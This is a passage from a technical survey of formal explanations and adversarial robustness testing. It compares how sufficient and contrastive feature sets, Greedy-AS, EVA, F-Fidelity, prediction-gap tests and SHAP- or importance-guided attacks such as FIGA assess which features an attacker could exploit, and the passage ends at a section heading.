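| Newness | Newness | 0.1 | Proved safe, stays free |
| Distance | Newness, distance | 0.4 | Proved safe, stays free |
| Frequency | Newness, distance, frequency | 0.7 | Attack found, fixed |
| Amount | Newness, distance, amount | 0.9 | Attack found, fixed |

The algorithm returns {amount, frequency}. While these two stay fixed, no change of up to 0.1 in the others can stop the detector from flagging the transaction. The set is minimal because the algorithm found an attack when it tried freeing each of the two, and an attack still works when more features are freed later.

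In the reverse order, the amount comes first and stays free, since 0.5 is less than 0.55. Freeing any one of the other three features would then make an attack possible, so the algorithm keeps them all fixed and returns {distance, frequency, newness}. Both answers are correct and minimal, but one has two features and the other has three.

The second answer leaves out the amount, the feature with the largest weight in the model. This does not show that the amount is harmless. It cannot flip the decision while the other three features are fixed, but it can in combination with any one of them, even newness, which has the smallest weight.

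### How each kind of set determines the other

The fraud detector has four contrastive sets and three minimal sufficient sets at this budget.

| Contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| {amount, distance} | {amount, distance} |
| {amount, frequency} | {amount, frequency} |
| {amount, newness} | {distance, frequency, newness} |
| {distance, frequency} | |

Every set in one column shares at least one feature with every set in the other. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one feature with each member of the collection. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any norm and budget, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa.

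If a fixed set contained no feature from some contrastive set, all the features in that contrastive set would be free, and an attacker could use them to change the decision. If the fixed set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, no contrastive set is completely free, so the attacker cannot change the decision. To protect this transaction by locking features, a defender therefore has to lock at least one from every contrastive set. The smallest such set is the amount and either distance or frequency.

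*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses the duality to list both contrastive sets and minimal sufficient sets. Its program repeatedly splits the features into free and fixed, each time choosing a split that earlier results have not settled. If an attack on the free features exists, they contain a contrastive set, and the program removes features from them until it reaches one. If no attack exists, the fixed features contain a minimal sufficient set, and the program removes features from those until it reaches one. It stops when it has settled every possible split.

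With a complete list, a tester can rank features on the basis of proof, scoring each by the share of contrastive sets that contain it. In the example, the amount scores 3/4, distance and frequency 1/2 each, and newness 1/4. The tester can also use the list to answer the worst-k question, because an attacker who may pick any k features can succeed within the budget exactly when k is at least the size of the smallest contrastive set.

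But the list can be far too long to complete. If a model has 20 equally important features and changing any ten of them flips the decision, there are 184,756 contrastive sets. Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 sets per image in their image experiments.

### Set sizes and run times on image networks

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to networks that classify MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs. It allowed each pixel to change by up to 5% of its range on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB, and gave the verifier up to 300 seconds per call. It also compared trying the pixels in random order with starting from those whose replacement least affects the model's confidence.

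| Order and verifier | MNIST pixels fixed | MNIST time | GTSRB pixels fixed | GTSRB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive first, complete | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| Random, complete | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| Least sensitive first, incomplete | 331 | 106 s | 385 | 858 s |
| Random, incomplete | 467 | 100 s | 400 | 816 s |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so in the best case the algorithm fixed about 23% of them. The number of fixed pixels depended heavily on the pixel order and the verifier. The incomplete verifier gives larger fixed sets because the algorithm must fix every pixel that the verifier cannot prove safe to perturb, even if no attack exists. A large set can therefore result from a weak verifier or a poor pixel order as well as from a fragile model.

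The sufficient sets for digits often include black background pixels, because whitening them could turn one digit into another. Gradient-times-input would give those pixels a score of zero, so a top-k region based on it would leave them out.

Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, a sampling method that looks for features that almost guarantee a prediction. It took only 13 seconds per MNIST image but chose 495 pixels on average. When the researchers overlaid each explanation's chosen pixels on 1,000 other images, the prediction held every time for only 37 of 100 explanations. This test was harsher than the VeriX guarantee, which covers changes of only up to 5% in the other pixels.

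Later work reduces the number of calls by freeing a block of features at once. If the verifier proves the whole block safe, one call replaces many. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports that a binary search over blocks saves time without changing the set sizes, while QuickXplain, a divide-and-conquer method, saves less time but gives smaller sets. Reusing work from earlier calls can also save time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points out that successive calls differ only in which features are fixed.

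The size of the network is a harder obstacle. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Twenty ReLUs have about a million on-off patterns, and an exact verifier may have to check a great many of them separately. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) puts the practical range for provably minimal sets at 20 to 60 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva computed sets for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, but these networks have only five features, so each set took five calls to the verifier.

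De Palma and colleagues also tried a network with about 230,000 ReLUs on three MNIST images and three CIFAR-10 images. With a limit of 60 seconds per verifier call, the standard algorithm took about four hours per MNIST image and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image. It fixed an average of 452 MNIST pixels without finding any attacks, so they all stayed fixed only because the verifier ran out of time. The sets of fixed pixels are still sufficient, but they could be much larger than necessary.

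Their alternative marks such pixels as unknown and leaves them free in later calls, which widens the region and makes attacks easier to find. On the same MNIST images, it found attacks for 207 pixels and left 249 unknown, taking about 74 minutes per image. The pixels with attacks are more informative for a tester, although each attack may also change pixels that are unknown or that the verifier had cleared.

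Contrastive sets can be just as large. Using 30 processors, Izza and Marques-Silva found sets averaging 186 pixels for one MNIST network at a budget of 0.08, in about ten minutes per image. For a convolutional network at a budget of 0.15, the sets averaged 572 pixels, or 73% of the image. The search for each set began with the pixels changed by one attack, which made up about 72% of the image on average, so the search seems to have removed hardly any pixels. An attack that changes far fewer pixels may exist for the same images, because minimality rules out only smaller sets inside the one the algorithm returned.

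### How the budget changes the answer

The same input can have different sufficient sets at different budgets. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. If there is no limit on the changes to the input (1, 1, 1), changing any one of the three features can flip the decision, so all three must stay fixed. With an L1 budget of 1, flipping it requires changing x₁, so fixing x₁ is enough.

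A larger budget can also split a contrastive set into smaller ones. In another of their examples, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 has to change two features together, while an attacker with a budget of 1 can succeed with either one alone. The minimal sufficient sets go from two sets of one feature each to a single set of two. (The paper says that the number of such sets never falls as the budget grows, but this example contradicts it.)

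The minimum number of features that must stay fixed never falls as the attack budget grows. Every attack that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so any set of fixed features that is sufficient at the larger budget is also sufficient at the smaller one.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, measured this growth on neural additive models, which add up the outputs of several small networks. For the simplest kind, in which each network takes one feature, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an efficient method for finding the sufficient set with the fewest features. This case is easier because each feature's worst effect is a separate number, as in the fraud detector. A tester can free the features with the smallest effects first and stop when freeing the next one would allow an attack.

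That shortcut fails when the small networks share features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the fewest features to fix is then as hard as it is for general networks in the worst case, even if each small network takes only a few features. They avoid the problem by using a stricter condition, strong sufficiency, under which a shared feature can take a different value in each small network.

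For example, suppose two small networks share one free feature. When its value is 0, they output −2 and 3, and when its value is 1, they output 3 and −2. The total is always 1, so the decision is safe. The strict condition also covers the impossible combination of −2 and −2, which totals −4, so it would require fixing the feature. A strongly sufficient set is always sufficient, but it may contain more features than necessary. The same relaxation is not used to find contrastive sets, because the resulting attack might not correspond to any real input.

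On the Heart Disease dataset, which has 13 features and 61 test patients, they compared an L-infinity budget of 0.1 with the whole admissible input space. In the second setting, each continuous feature could take any value in the range of the training data. The table gives the average share of features that each method fixed.

| Method | Budget 0.1 | Patients solved | Whole space | Patients solved |
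|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sufficiency | 29.1% | 61 | 61.2% | 60 |
| Deletion, standard order | 27.1% | 48 | 53.5% | 51 |
| Deletion, least sensitive first | 34.2% | 11 | 53.5% | 13 |

For the strong-sufficiency method, the average set size rose from about four features to eight, and the average run time rose from 131 to 303 seconds. The sets grow because a wider range makes more attacks possible, and a sufficient set has to block all of them. The deletion averages come from different patients in the two settings, so the strong-sufficiency row is the better comparison. A hospital that fixed only the four features it needed at a budget of 0.1 could still be exposed to someone who can enter any plausible value.

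Even at the same budget, two methods can return different sets of features that each guarantee the prediction when held fixed. For one patient whom the model predicted to be free of heart disease, the strong-sufficiency method returned five features, including chest-pain type and thalassemia status. A deletion method returned eight, including chest-pain type but not thalassemia status.

### What proofs add to attacks, and their limits

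A failed attack does not prove that a region is safe, so attacks alone cannot confirm either kind of set. Establishing a minimal sufficient set requires a proof that the free features cannot change the decision, and a successful attack for each fixed feature. Establishing a contrastive set requires one successful attack and, for each feature in the set, a proof that the set becomes harmless without it. If a tester ran the deletion algorithm with PGD instead of a verifier, then whenever PGD missed an attack, the tester could free a feature that should have stayed fixed, and the remaining fixed features might not guarantee the decision.

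A tester who already knows which features an attacker controls doesn't need to search for a minimal set. One verifier call can show whether perturbing those features within the budget can change the decision. If it can't, the remaining features form a sufficient set.

Each of these proofs covers only one input, so a tester has to repeat the work on other inputs to learn about a model's attack surface in general. The computation can take too long even for small tabular models. On a bike-rental dataset with 12 features, Refaeli and colleagues allowed an hour per input and got a usable result for only 1,096 of 3,450 inputs when the small networks could each take up to four features.

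The proofs also usually treat features as independent. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva note that robustness tools based on automated reasoning assume that every combination of feature values is possible. In the Lending Club records, however, the monthly instalment has to match the loan amount. A verifier that ignores this rule might report the loan amount as a contrastive set by itself, even though a real attacker would also have to change the instalment, because a lender could reject a record where the two didn't match.

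A proof that a set of fixed features is sufficient still holds if the verifier checked infeasible inputs too, because it checked all the feasible ones. But the set may include features that didn't need fixing, and a contrastive set may describe an attack that nobody could carry out. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) account for domain rules by counting a changed input as an attack only if it satisfies them. Freeing more features never removes an attack under this definition, so the deletion algorithm and the duality still work if the verifier can handle the rules.

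## Experiments that perturb top-ranked features to test the ranking

Verifiers cannot yet find small sufficient sets for large image networks, so most researchers check an importance ranking by experiment. They perturb the top-ranked features and record how much the model's output changes. Hsieh and colleagues score rankings with two restricted distances. A good ranking should give a small distance, which they call Robustness-S, for the top-k features and a large one for the remaining features.

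Both scores measure the quality of the ranking. The researchers keep the model fixed and compare different rankings of its features, although the name "robustness" makes it easy to mistake the result for a measure of the model.

### Why small perturbations replaced removal

Two older tests, deletion and insertion, remove features. Deletion replaces the top-ranked features with a reference value, such as black for a pixel, and records the model's score for the original class, which should fall quickly. Insertion replaces everything except the top-ranked features, and the score should stay high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that, for text, the drops in score from these two operations are called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively.

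Removing a feature by setting it to a reference value has no effect if the feature already equals that value. Hsieh and colleagues prove that adding such a feature to the top-ranked set leaves the deletion and insertion scores unchanged, however much the model depends on that feature. On MNIST with a black reference, this applies to the whole background. Blurring has a similar problem because it hardly changes a region that is already blurred. Drawing replacement values from a generative model introduces that model's biases.

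An adversarial perturbation needs no reference value. PGD can brighten a black pixel or darken a white one, whichever does more damage. The tester still has to choose a norm, which can matter as much as the choice of reference value. In the linear model with five heavy and 95 light features, ranking by weight is correct, yet under L-infinity a successful attack needs a larger change when it perturbs only the top five than when it perturbs only the rest, so the ranking seems to fail. The top five still beat every other choice of five features on both scores, so the scores are more reliable for comparing rankings at the same k than for judging a single ranking.

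### From a ranking to one number

A single k would favour rankings that happen to do well at that size, so Hsieh and colleagues combine the distances at several values of k into one score. It is the area under the curve of distance against k, with straight lines joining neighbouring points:

area = Σ (yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁)/2 × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

where x is the size of the set and y the distance. A good ranking has a small area for the top-k features and a large one for the rest. For text, they rank whole words, use the top five, and perturb the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model.

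The same calculation on the 100-feature model, with L2 distances at three values of k, shows how much the ranking can affect the area.

| Ranking | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest first | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.621 | 28.6 |
| Lightest first | 6.48 | 3.24 | 2.05 | 152 |

The second area is more than five times the first, though both rows describe one model and one input, whose all-features distance is 0.594.

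### How Greedy-AS picks features

Greedy-AS builds a ranking by directly optimising one of the two scores. In each round, it adds each of 5,000 random groups of unchosen features to the features already chosen and uses PGD to estimate the distance for each combined set. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the distance from the features in the group. Each feature's coefficient estimates its Banzhaf value, which is the average change in distance from adding the feature, taken over all possible groups of the other unchosen features. To minimise the top-k score, Greedy-AS adds the 5% of features with the lowest estimated values to the chosen set and starts the next round.

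The three-feature alarm, on which plain greedy selection failed, shows why this can help. Perturbing sensors a and b together can silence the alarm at a distance of 0.4, while perturbing c alone takes a distance of 2.0. Suppose the attack stops searching at a distance of 3 and records that distance whenever it fails.

- Adding a to nothing, to b, to c, and to b and c together changes the distance by 0, −2.6, 0 and −1.67. The average is −1.07.
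- Adding c to nothing, to a, to b, and to a and b together changes it by −1, −1, −1 and −0.07. The average is −0.77.

If the method picks one feature per round, it takes a or b first. In the next round, the other sensor averages −2.13 and c only −0.53, so the method finds the worst pair. But this depends on where the search stops. With a limit of 5, c would average −2.27 and a only −1.57, so the method would pick c first and miss the worst pair, ending with the same pair as plain greedy selection.

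Hsieh and colleagues also tried a single round of Banzhaf values. On MNIST it reached a top-k area of 83.59, almost as low as the full method's, so nearly all of the improvement over plain greedy selection came from trying features in groups. Repeating the rounds improved the complement score more, from 86.37 to 98.01. The full method took an average of 136 seconds to find the top 20% of features in an ImageNet photograph, while computing the gradient took 0.02 seconds.

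### Results on images and text

The experiments used the L2 norm, PGD with 100 steps, and 100 random examples for each result. The models were a convolutional network for MNIST with 99% accuracy, a standard ResNet for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and a network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. The areas for the image models were as follows.

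| Ranking | MNIST, top-k (lower is better) | MNIST, rest (higher is better) | ImageNet, top-k (lower is better) | ImageNet, rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
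| BBMP | 176.61 | 78.58 | 158.01 | 21.56 |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS came first on both scores. It also did so on Yahoo! Answers, where its top-k area was 2.41, compared with 2.91 for the gradient and 7.64 for a random ranking. The plain gradient did surprisingly well for a method that takes so little compute, and on ImageNet its top-k area was not significantly different from that of Greedy-AS. Hsieh and colleagues suspect the gradient did well because it uses no reference value.

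Three methods did worse than a random ranking on the ImageNet top-k score. SHAP and leave-one-out were slightly worse, and BBMP (black-box meaningful perturbation, which looks for a region whose removal changes the prediction) was almost three times as bad. A random ranking is harder to beat on large images. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, a random 5% is about 2,500 pixels scattered across the picture, and some of them are likely to be useful to an attacker.

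However, all three methods beat the random ranking on the complement score. So one ranking can be better than another on one score and worse on the other score. The three-feature alarm is an example. Suppose one explanation ranks sensor a first and another ranks sensor c first.

| Explanation | Distance when only this feature may change | Distance when only the others may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | Infinite | 2.0 |
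| Feature c | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The top-k score favors c because an attacker can have some effect by perturbing c alone. The complement score favors a because freezing a blocks the attack that uses both sensors. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call such tests rank-non-equivalent. They show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can each reverse another's ordering of the same two explanations. They conclude that anyone choosing a test must justify the choice by how the explanation will be used.

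The case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, giving the main reasons for the refusal. One bank proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP. This may be a sensible way to explain what contributed to the refusal, but to find out how an applicant could manipulate the model, one needs to rank features by how much changing them affects the model's output.

### Mistaking a ranking's score for the model's robustness

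All the MNIST results come from the same network, but the top-k area is more than twice as large for the random ranking as for Greedy-AS. The area therefore depends on how the pixels are ranked and does not, by itself, measure the network's robustness.

A low top-k distance proves that a small attack exists, but that attack exists regardless of which ranking the tester uses. So when one ranking gives a lower score than another on the same model, the difference is evidence that the first ranking is better, not that the model is less robust.

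A high top-k distance is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the ranking may have missed the features that matter. Using the same ranking method on two models doesn't remove this ambiguity, since the method may work better on one than the other. For example, if one model's output is saturated, its gradients may be close to zero and nearly useless for ranking. Its top-k distance could then be high even though a slightly larger perturbation of other features would make it fail.

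Comparing the score with r(all) on the same inputs shows how much vulnerability the restriction hides. Random rankings at the same k are also a useful baseline. The catalogue of explanation tests by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists random selections among the usual baselines, along with simple edge detectors for images. It classifies the method of Hsieh and colleagues as a variant of these tests that replaces fixed perturbations with adversarial ones.

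### EVA and the closest adversarial example

EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis), a method by Fel and colleagues, freezes a group of features and measures how much this weakens the best attack on the rest. They call the strength of that attack the adversarial overlap.

Fel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, EVA finds the best possible set for the top-k score once k is large enough. They start from the closest adversarial example and set the budget to exactly its distance.

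1. If the closest adversarial example changes a feature, freezing that feature rules the example out. The overlap falls, and the feature gets a positive score.
2. If the example leaves a feature unchanged, freezing it makes no difference, and the feature gets zero.
3. EVA therefore ranks all the changed features above all the unchanged ones. If there are m changed features, the top m are enough to build the closest adversarial example, so r(S) equals r(all) from k = m onwards. No ranking can do better.

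The result has three limitations. First, it applies only when k is at least m, and under L2 or L-infinity the closest adversarial example often changes nearly every feature. In the 100-feature model it changes all 100, so the guarantee begins at k = 100, where every ranking gives the same set. Second, the proof assumes that there is only one closest adversarial example. The alarm that needs both readings to be high violates this assumption because lowering either reading is enough to stop it, which is also why each sensor scored zero when frozen alone. Third, the proof uses the exact overlap, while EVA computes only an upper bound on it.

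In practice, EVA's results depend on how tight the verifier's bounds are. On MNIST, switching from the loosest verifier to the tightest lowered EVA's top-k score from 0.077 to 0.069 and its deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089 (lower is better for both). Verifying the full ImageNet network required too much computation, so Fel and colleagues sampled random perturbations to estimate the range of values at a late layer and verified only the layers after it. This estimate removes the guarantee that full verification provides.

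### Does Greedy-AS win because it optimises its own test?

Greedy-AS searches for the features that minimise r(S), so it unsurprisingly gets the lowest r(S), as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. Fel and colleagues add that PGD is used both to build the ranking and to test it. If PGD performs poorly on some set of features, Greedy-AS will avoid that set and the test will support that choice, even though a better attack might succeed there.

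In reply to the first objection, Hsieh and colleagues tested Greedy-AS on deletion and insertion, which it doesn't optimise, filling the removed pixels with random values. On MNIST it had the best score on both. Its deletion area, where lower is better, was 94.24 (the next best was 113.21), and its insertion area, where higher is better, was 270.75 (the next best was 228.64). On ImageNet it was also best in insertion, but SHAP was clearly better in deletion, with an area of 143.27 compared with 219.52 for Greedy-AS.

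They suspect that SHAP did best because it picked pixels that are vulnerable to perturbation but meaningless to people. That explanation doesn't fit well with SHAP's top-k score on ImageNet, which was worse than random. If SHAP had found especially vulnerable pixels, PGD should have needed only small changes to them. Perhaps those pixels are sensitive to large random replacements but not to small, carefully chosen changes. For a security tester, vulnerable pixels are still part of the attack surface even if they mean nothing to people.

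The fill value makes the reply harder to assess. These are deletion areas on MNIST with the removed pixels set to black, grey or white. Lower areas are better.

| Ranking | Black | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66.36 | 271.11 | 647.68 |
| Counterfactual | 840.78 | 90.50 | 101.31 |
| Plain gradient | 214.81 | 209.83 | 364.01 |
| Greedy-AS | 252.44 | 155.59 | 223.99 |
| Random | 453.01 | 392.69 | 495.91 |

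SHAP goes from the best ranking to one worse than random when the fill color changes from black to white. The counterfactual method, which looks for a nearby input that the model classifies differently, shows the opposite pattern. SHAP used black as its own baseline, so testing with black fill favors it. Greedy-AS is more stable, but with black fill even the plain gradient outperforms it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) adds that how a tester groups pixels into regions and the order of removal can also change the outcome, and therefore treats such tests as complementary evidence.

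Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own networks, also with random fill, and got a very different result on MNIST.

| Ranking | Top-k (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.260 | 0.497 |
| EVA | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.736 |
| Plain gradient | 0.071 | 0.193 | 0.633 |

Greedy-AS again had the best top-k score, but it ranked last of the nine methods on both deletion and insertion, so the earlier results on those two measures did not carry over to a second network on the same dataset. Part of the difference may be due to architecture, since this network had only fully connected layers and the earlier one was convolutional.

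This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a prediction, but less serious for a tester looking for the weakest k features, who wants the lowest r(S). Greedy-AS found the lowest r(S) on MNIST and ImageNet in both papers. EVA came close on MNIST and took 1.29 seconds for a batch of explanations that took Greedy-AS 335 seconds. The plain gradient did only slightly worse than EVA and was even faster.

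### When removal tests rank explanations backwards

A removal test can go wrong even with a sensible fill value, because a photograph with black holes in it looks unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may drop because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels were important. (An adversarial example is strange too, but that is no defect when the question is what an attacker could do.)

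*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests that remove top-ranked features can recover a known ranking of explanations. The ranking was created by taking good explanations and replacing a growing share of each with noise, from none to all of it. A score of −1 means the test matched the ranking perfectly, and +1 means it reversed it completely. For explanations from Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), ordinary removal scored 0.81, which means it placed noisier explanations above better ones almost throughout. ROAR, which retrains the model on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, scored 0.99. One likely reason is that the retrained model can identify the class from the shape of the removed area.

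The paper's own test, F-Fidelity, scored −0.60. It first fine-tunes the model on images with random parts missing, so that the training data includes images with gaps. It then removes a random share of the top-ranked features, never more than was missing during fine-tuning. On a second image dataset, Tiny ImageNet, F-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly, while ordinary removal scored −0.97 and ROAR scored 0.63.

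Removing the lowest-ranked features was much more reliable on these image datasets than removing the top-ranked ones, and all the tests recovered the right order. On sensor data from boilers, removing the top-ranked features worked for every test, but removing the lowest-ranked ones gave a correlation of only 0.22 for ordinary removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, where 1 would be perfect. Removing features from only one end of the ranking is therefore not dependable, so there is good reason to test both ends.

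F-Fidelity tests a fine-tuned copy of the model, which is a drawback for robustness testing because an attacker would attack the original. Fine-tuning on incomplete images may change which features the model relies on.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a way to choose k. They assume that the ranking is ideal and that features fall into tiers, with equal influence within each tier. Under these assumptions, the F-Fidelity score rises as k grows until k reaches the size of the top tier, and falls once k is large enough. The turning point therefore indicates how many features belong in the explanation. But the proof holds only if one extra feature from a higher tier outweighs any number from lower tiers. The 100-feature model doesn't meet this condition, because eleven light features together outweigh a heavy one.

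### Tests that mark down a correct ranking

For a linear model with no limits on its features, the gradient gives the ranking that an attacker would want. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The Directed Prediction Change* that this ranking scored barely above random on a standard removal test. They evaluated 4,744 explanations across linear models and neural networks, using a dataset of home-equity credit records and another of skin-lesion photographs.

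The cause is again the reference value. In the earlier example f = 3a + b − 0.5, with a = 0 and b = 1, setting a to zero changes nothing, so the removal test ranks b first, which is the wrong feature for an attacker to perturb. Iselborn and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, methods whose attributions add up exactly to the effects of removal are optimal under this test. Integrated gradients is one such method when the model is linear.

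The alternative test multiplies each change in the output by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the perturbation. If an attribution is positive and the test lowers the feature, the output should fall, so a fall counts in the attribution method's favour. With this scoring rule, the gradient ranks clearly first on the linear models, while a version of SHAP often scores below random on the credit data, so one choice in the scoring rule is enough to reverse the order of the methods. The test works less well on images, possibly because changing many pixels at once mixes perturbations in opposite directions.

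For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another source of unfairness. Attribution methods spread their scores differently, so the same test can remove more information for one method than for another. The paper proposes correcting each result for the expected loss of information. The restricted distance avoids part of this problem because every ranking frees the same number of features at a given k.

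### Prediction gaps and models built to deceive

Prediction-gap tests are common for tabular data. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the model's output when a tester perturbs the top n features, and the gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure for the bottom n. A good ranking should produce a large PGI and a small PGU. These tests resemble Hsieh and colleagues' pair, but they measure how much the output changes under a fixed perturbation, while Robustness-S measures the perturbation needed to reach a fixed outcome. They also average over perturbations instead of looking for the worst one, so they can miss a rare but damaging change.

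*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a simpler version, the share of inputs on which perturbing the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than perturbing the bottom-ranked one. It adds a fragility index, the share of supposedly irrelevant features whose perturbation still changes the prediction or the explanation. The index is useful because it covers the features that a top-k region holds fixed, but it counts each one separately, so it could miss many small effects that add up, like those of the 95 light features.

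*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction gaps on models built to hide discrimination. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, race or gender, for real records, but switched to one or two harmless "foil" features for the artificial records that SHAP or LIME (another attribution method) generates by perturbing real ones. The researchers wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected attribute or a foil, then checked whether each test rated the true one as better. PGI failed in 3 of 10 cases and PGU in 7 of 10. In one credit model, perturbing the protected attribute changed the output by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.148 for the foil.

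The proposed alternative, AXE, perturbs no features. It takes an explanation's top-ranked features, finds the real records most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's decisions on those records predict its decision on the record being explained. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten cases.

PGI's result for that credit model was wrong for an auditor looking for discrimination, but it may have been right for a security tester, because the model does respond more to the foil once a record looks artificial. If an applicant can submit such a record, the foil is part of the attack surface, and AXE would not reveal it.

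## Experiments that attack models through their top-ranked features

An attacker could use an importance ranking to decide which features to change. Real attacks search imperfectly, so a ranking might help them find failures they would otherwise miss, though it would not help a perfect attack on all the features. Some attacks change only the features ranked above a cut-off. Others can change any feature but favour the high-scoring ones, so their success rates are not evidence of how robust the model is when only the top k features can change.

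### FIGA on phishing detectors

In *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) built an attack for tabular data, called FIGA, and tested it mainly on models that detect phishing websites. FIGA ranks the features once for the whole dataset, then moves only the top n, each by the same amount, toward the average for legitimate sites. The total change is ε times the sum of the page's feature values, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If those values add up to 5 and ε is 0.5, the total change is 2.5, so FIGA moves each feature by 0.5 when n is 5, or by 0.05 when n is 50.

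The detectors had 52 features. The researchers perturbed the top n features for every n from 1 to 52, using budgets up to ε = 4 and five ranking methods. With a large enough budget, attacks on logistic regression and two neural networks succeeded every time at any n, so perturbing only the top feature exposed as many failures as perturbing all 52. Models built from decision trees were harder to fool. The success rate against them peaked at an n between 15 and 30 and then declined.

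An attacker who can change all 52 features could repeat the best 20-feature attack and leave the other 32 alone, so the decline doesn't mean that freezing features exposes more weaknesses. But FIGA has to move every feature it selects. If the values add up to 5 and ε is 4, each feature can cross its whole range when FIGA selects 20, but moves by only 0.38 when it selects all 52. A decision tree's output can change only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the smaller steps may do nothing. FIGA also uses class averages, not the model, to choose which way to move each feature, so some of the extra moves may make detection easier.

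The ranking method mattered less than n or the budget. All five methods did equally well against the models without trees. Random sets of features might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include a random ranking for comparison.

FIGA did much worse on working web pages. Gressel and colleagues limited it to eight features that they could increase by adding invisible elements to a page, and its average success rate was 13.05%, even with budgets of ε = 4 or more. Its success rate against logistic regression fell from 100% to 1.36%, the lowest of the six models. The single decision tree became the most vulnerable, at 24%.

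### Attacks guided by SHAP

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP values to guide an attack on tabular models that needs only the predicted class. The attack repeatedly picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to the size of its SHAP value, and changes it until the predicted class changes. It then moves features back toward their original values as long as the predicted class stays changed. Any feature with a nonzero SHAP value can be picked, but one with a value of 0.1 is picked a quarter as often as one with 0.4.

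Success rates were above 95% for every model on all five datasets. It's hard to credit the ranking for this, because the main results compare the attack with figures from other papers, not with the same attack on features picked uniformly at random. On credit-card approvals, for example, the attack fooled a logistic regression in 97.43% of cases, against 59.54% for an earlier black-box attack. But the two attacks were tested on different logistic regressions, with clean accuracies of 74.81% and 84.39%.

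The attack also uses an unusual distance measure that multiplies each squared change by the feature's SHAP value, so even a large change to an unimportant feature counts as small. Some of the successes may not be errors. In the Balance-Scale dataset, the task is to predict which way a scale tips from the weights and their distances from the centre, so changing a weight can change the right answer.

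Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) combine a hard limit with weighting in their attack on image models, described in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*. The attack changes only pixels whose SHAP value is large (they suggest at least two standard deviations) and whose brightness is near either end of its range. It moves each of these pixels toward the middle of the range by an amount proportional to its SHAP value. The number of pixels changed varies by image, with no fixed k.

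They compared it with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which can change every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error.

| Dataset | FGSM: misclassified | FGSM strength | SHAP attack: misclassified | SHAP attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 0.2 | 73% | 50 |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 0.01 | 89% | 80 |
| Handwritten digits | 34% | 0.2 | 60% | 1.5 |
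| Human faces | 69% | 0.2 | 98% | 60 |

The two attacks were not compared on the same scale. FGSM's strength is a change in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the SHAP attack's strength is a multiplier applied to the SHAP values. The researchers set both by eye so that the changes were barely noticeable. FGSM also looks surprisingly weak here, since gradient attacks usually defeat undefended networks with brightness changes much smaller than 0.2. Mollard and colleagues suggest that the gradients had become uninformative, in which case the SHAP attack may have beaten a baseline that was not working properly. A test of the ranking would need a working gradient attack under the same norm and budget.

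### Steering a fixed budget toward important pixels

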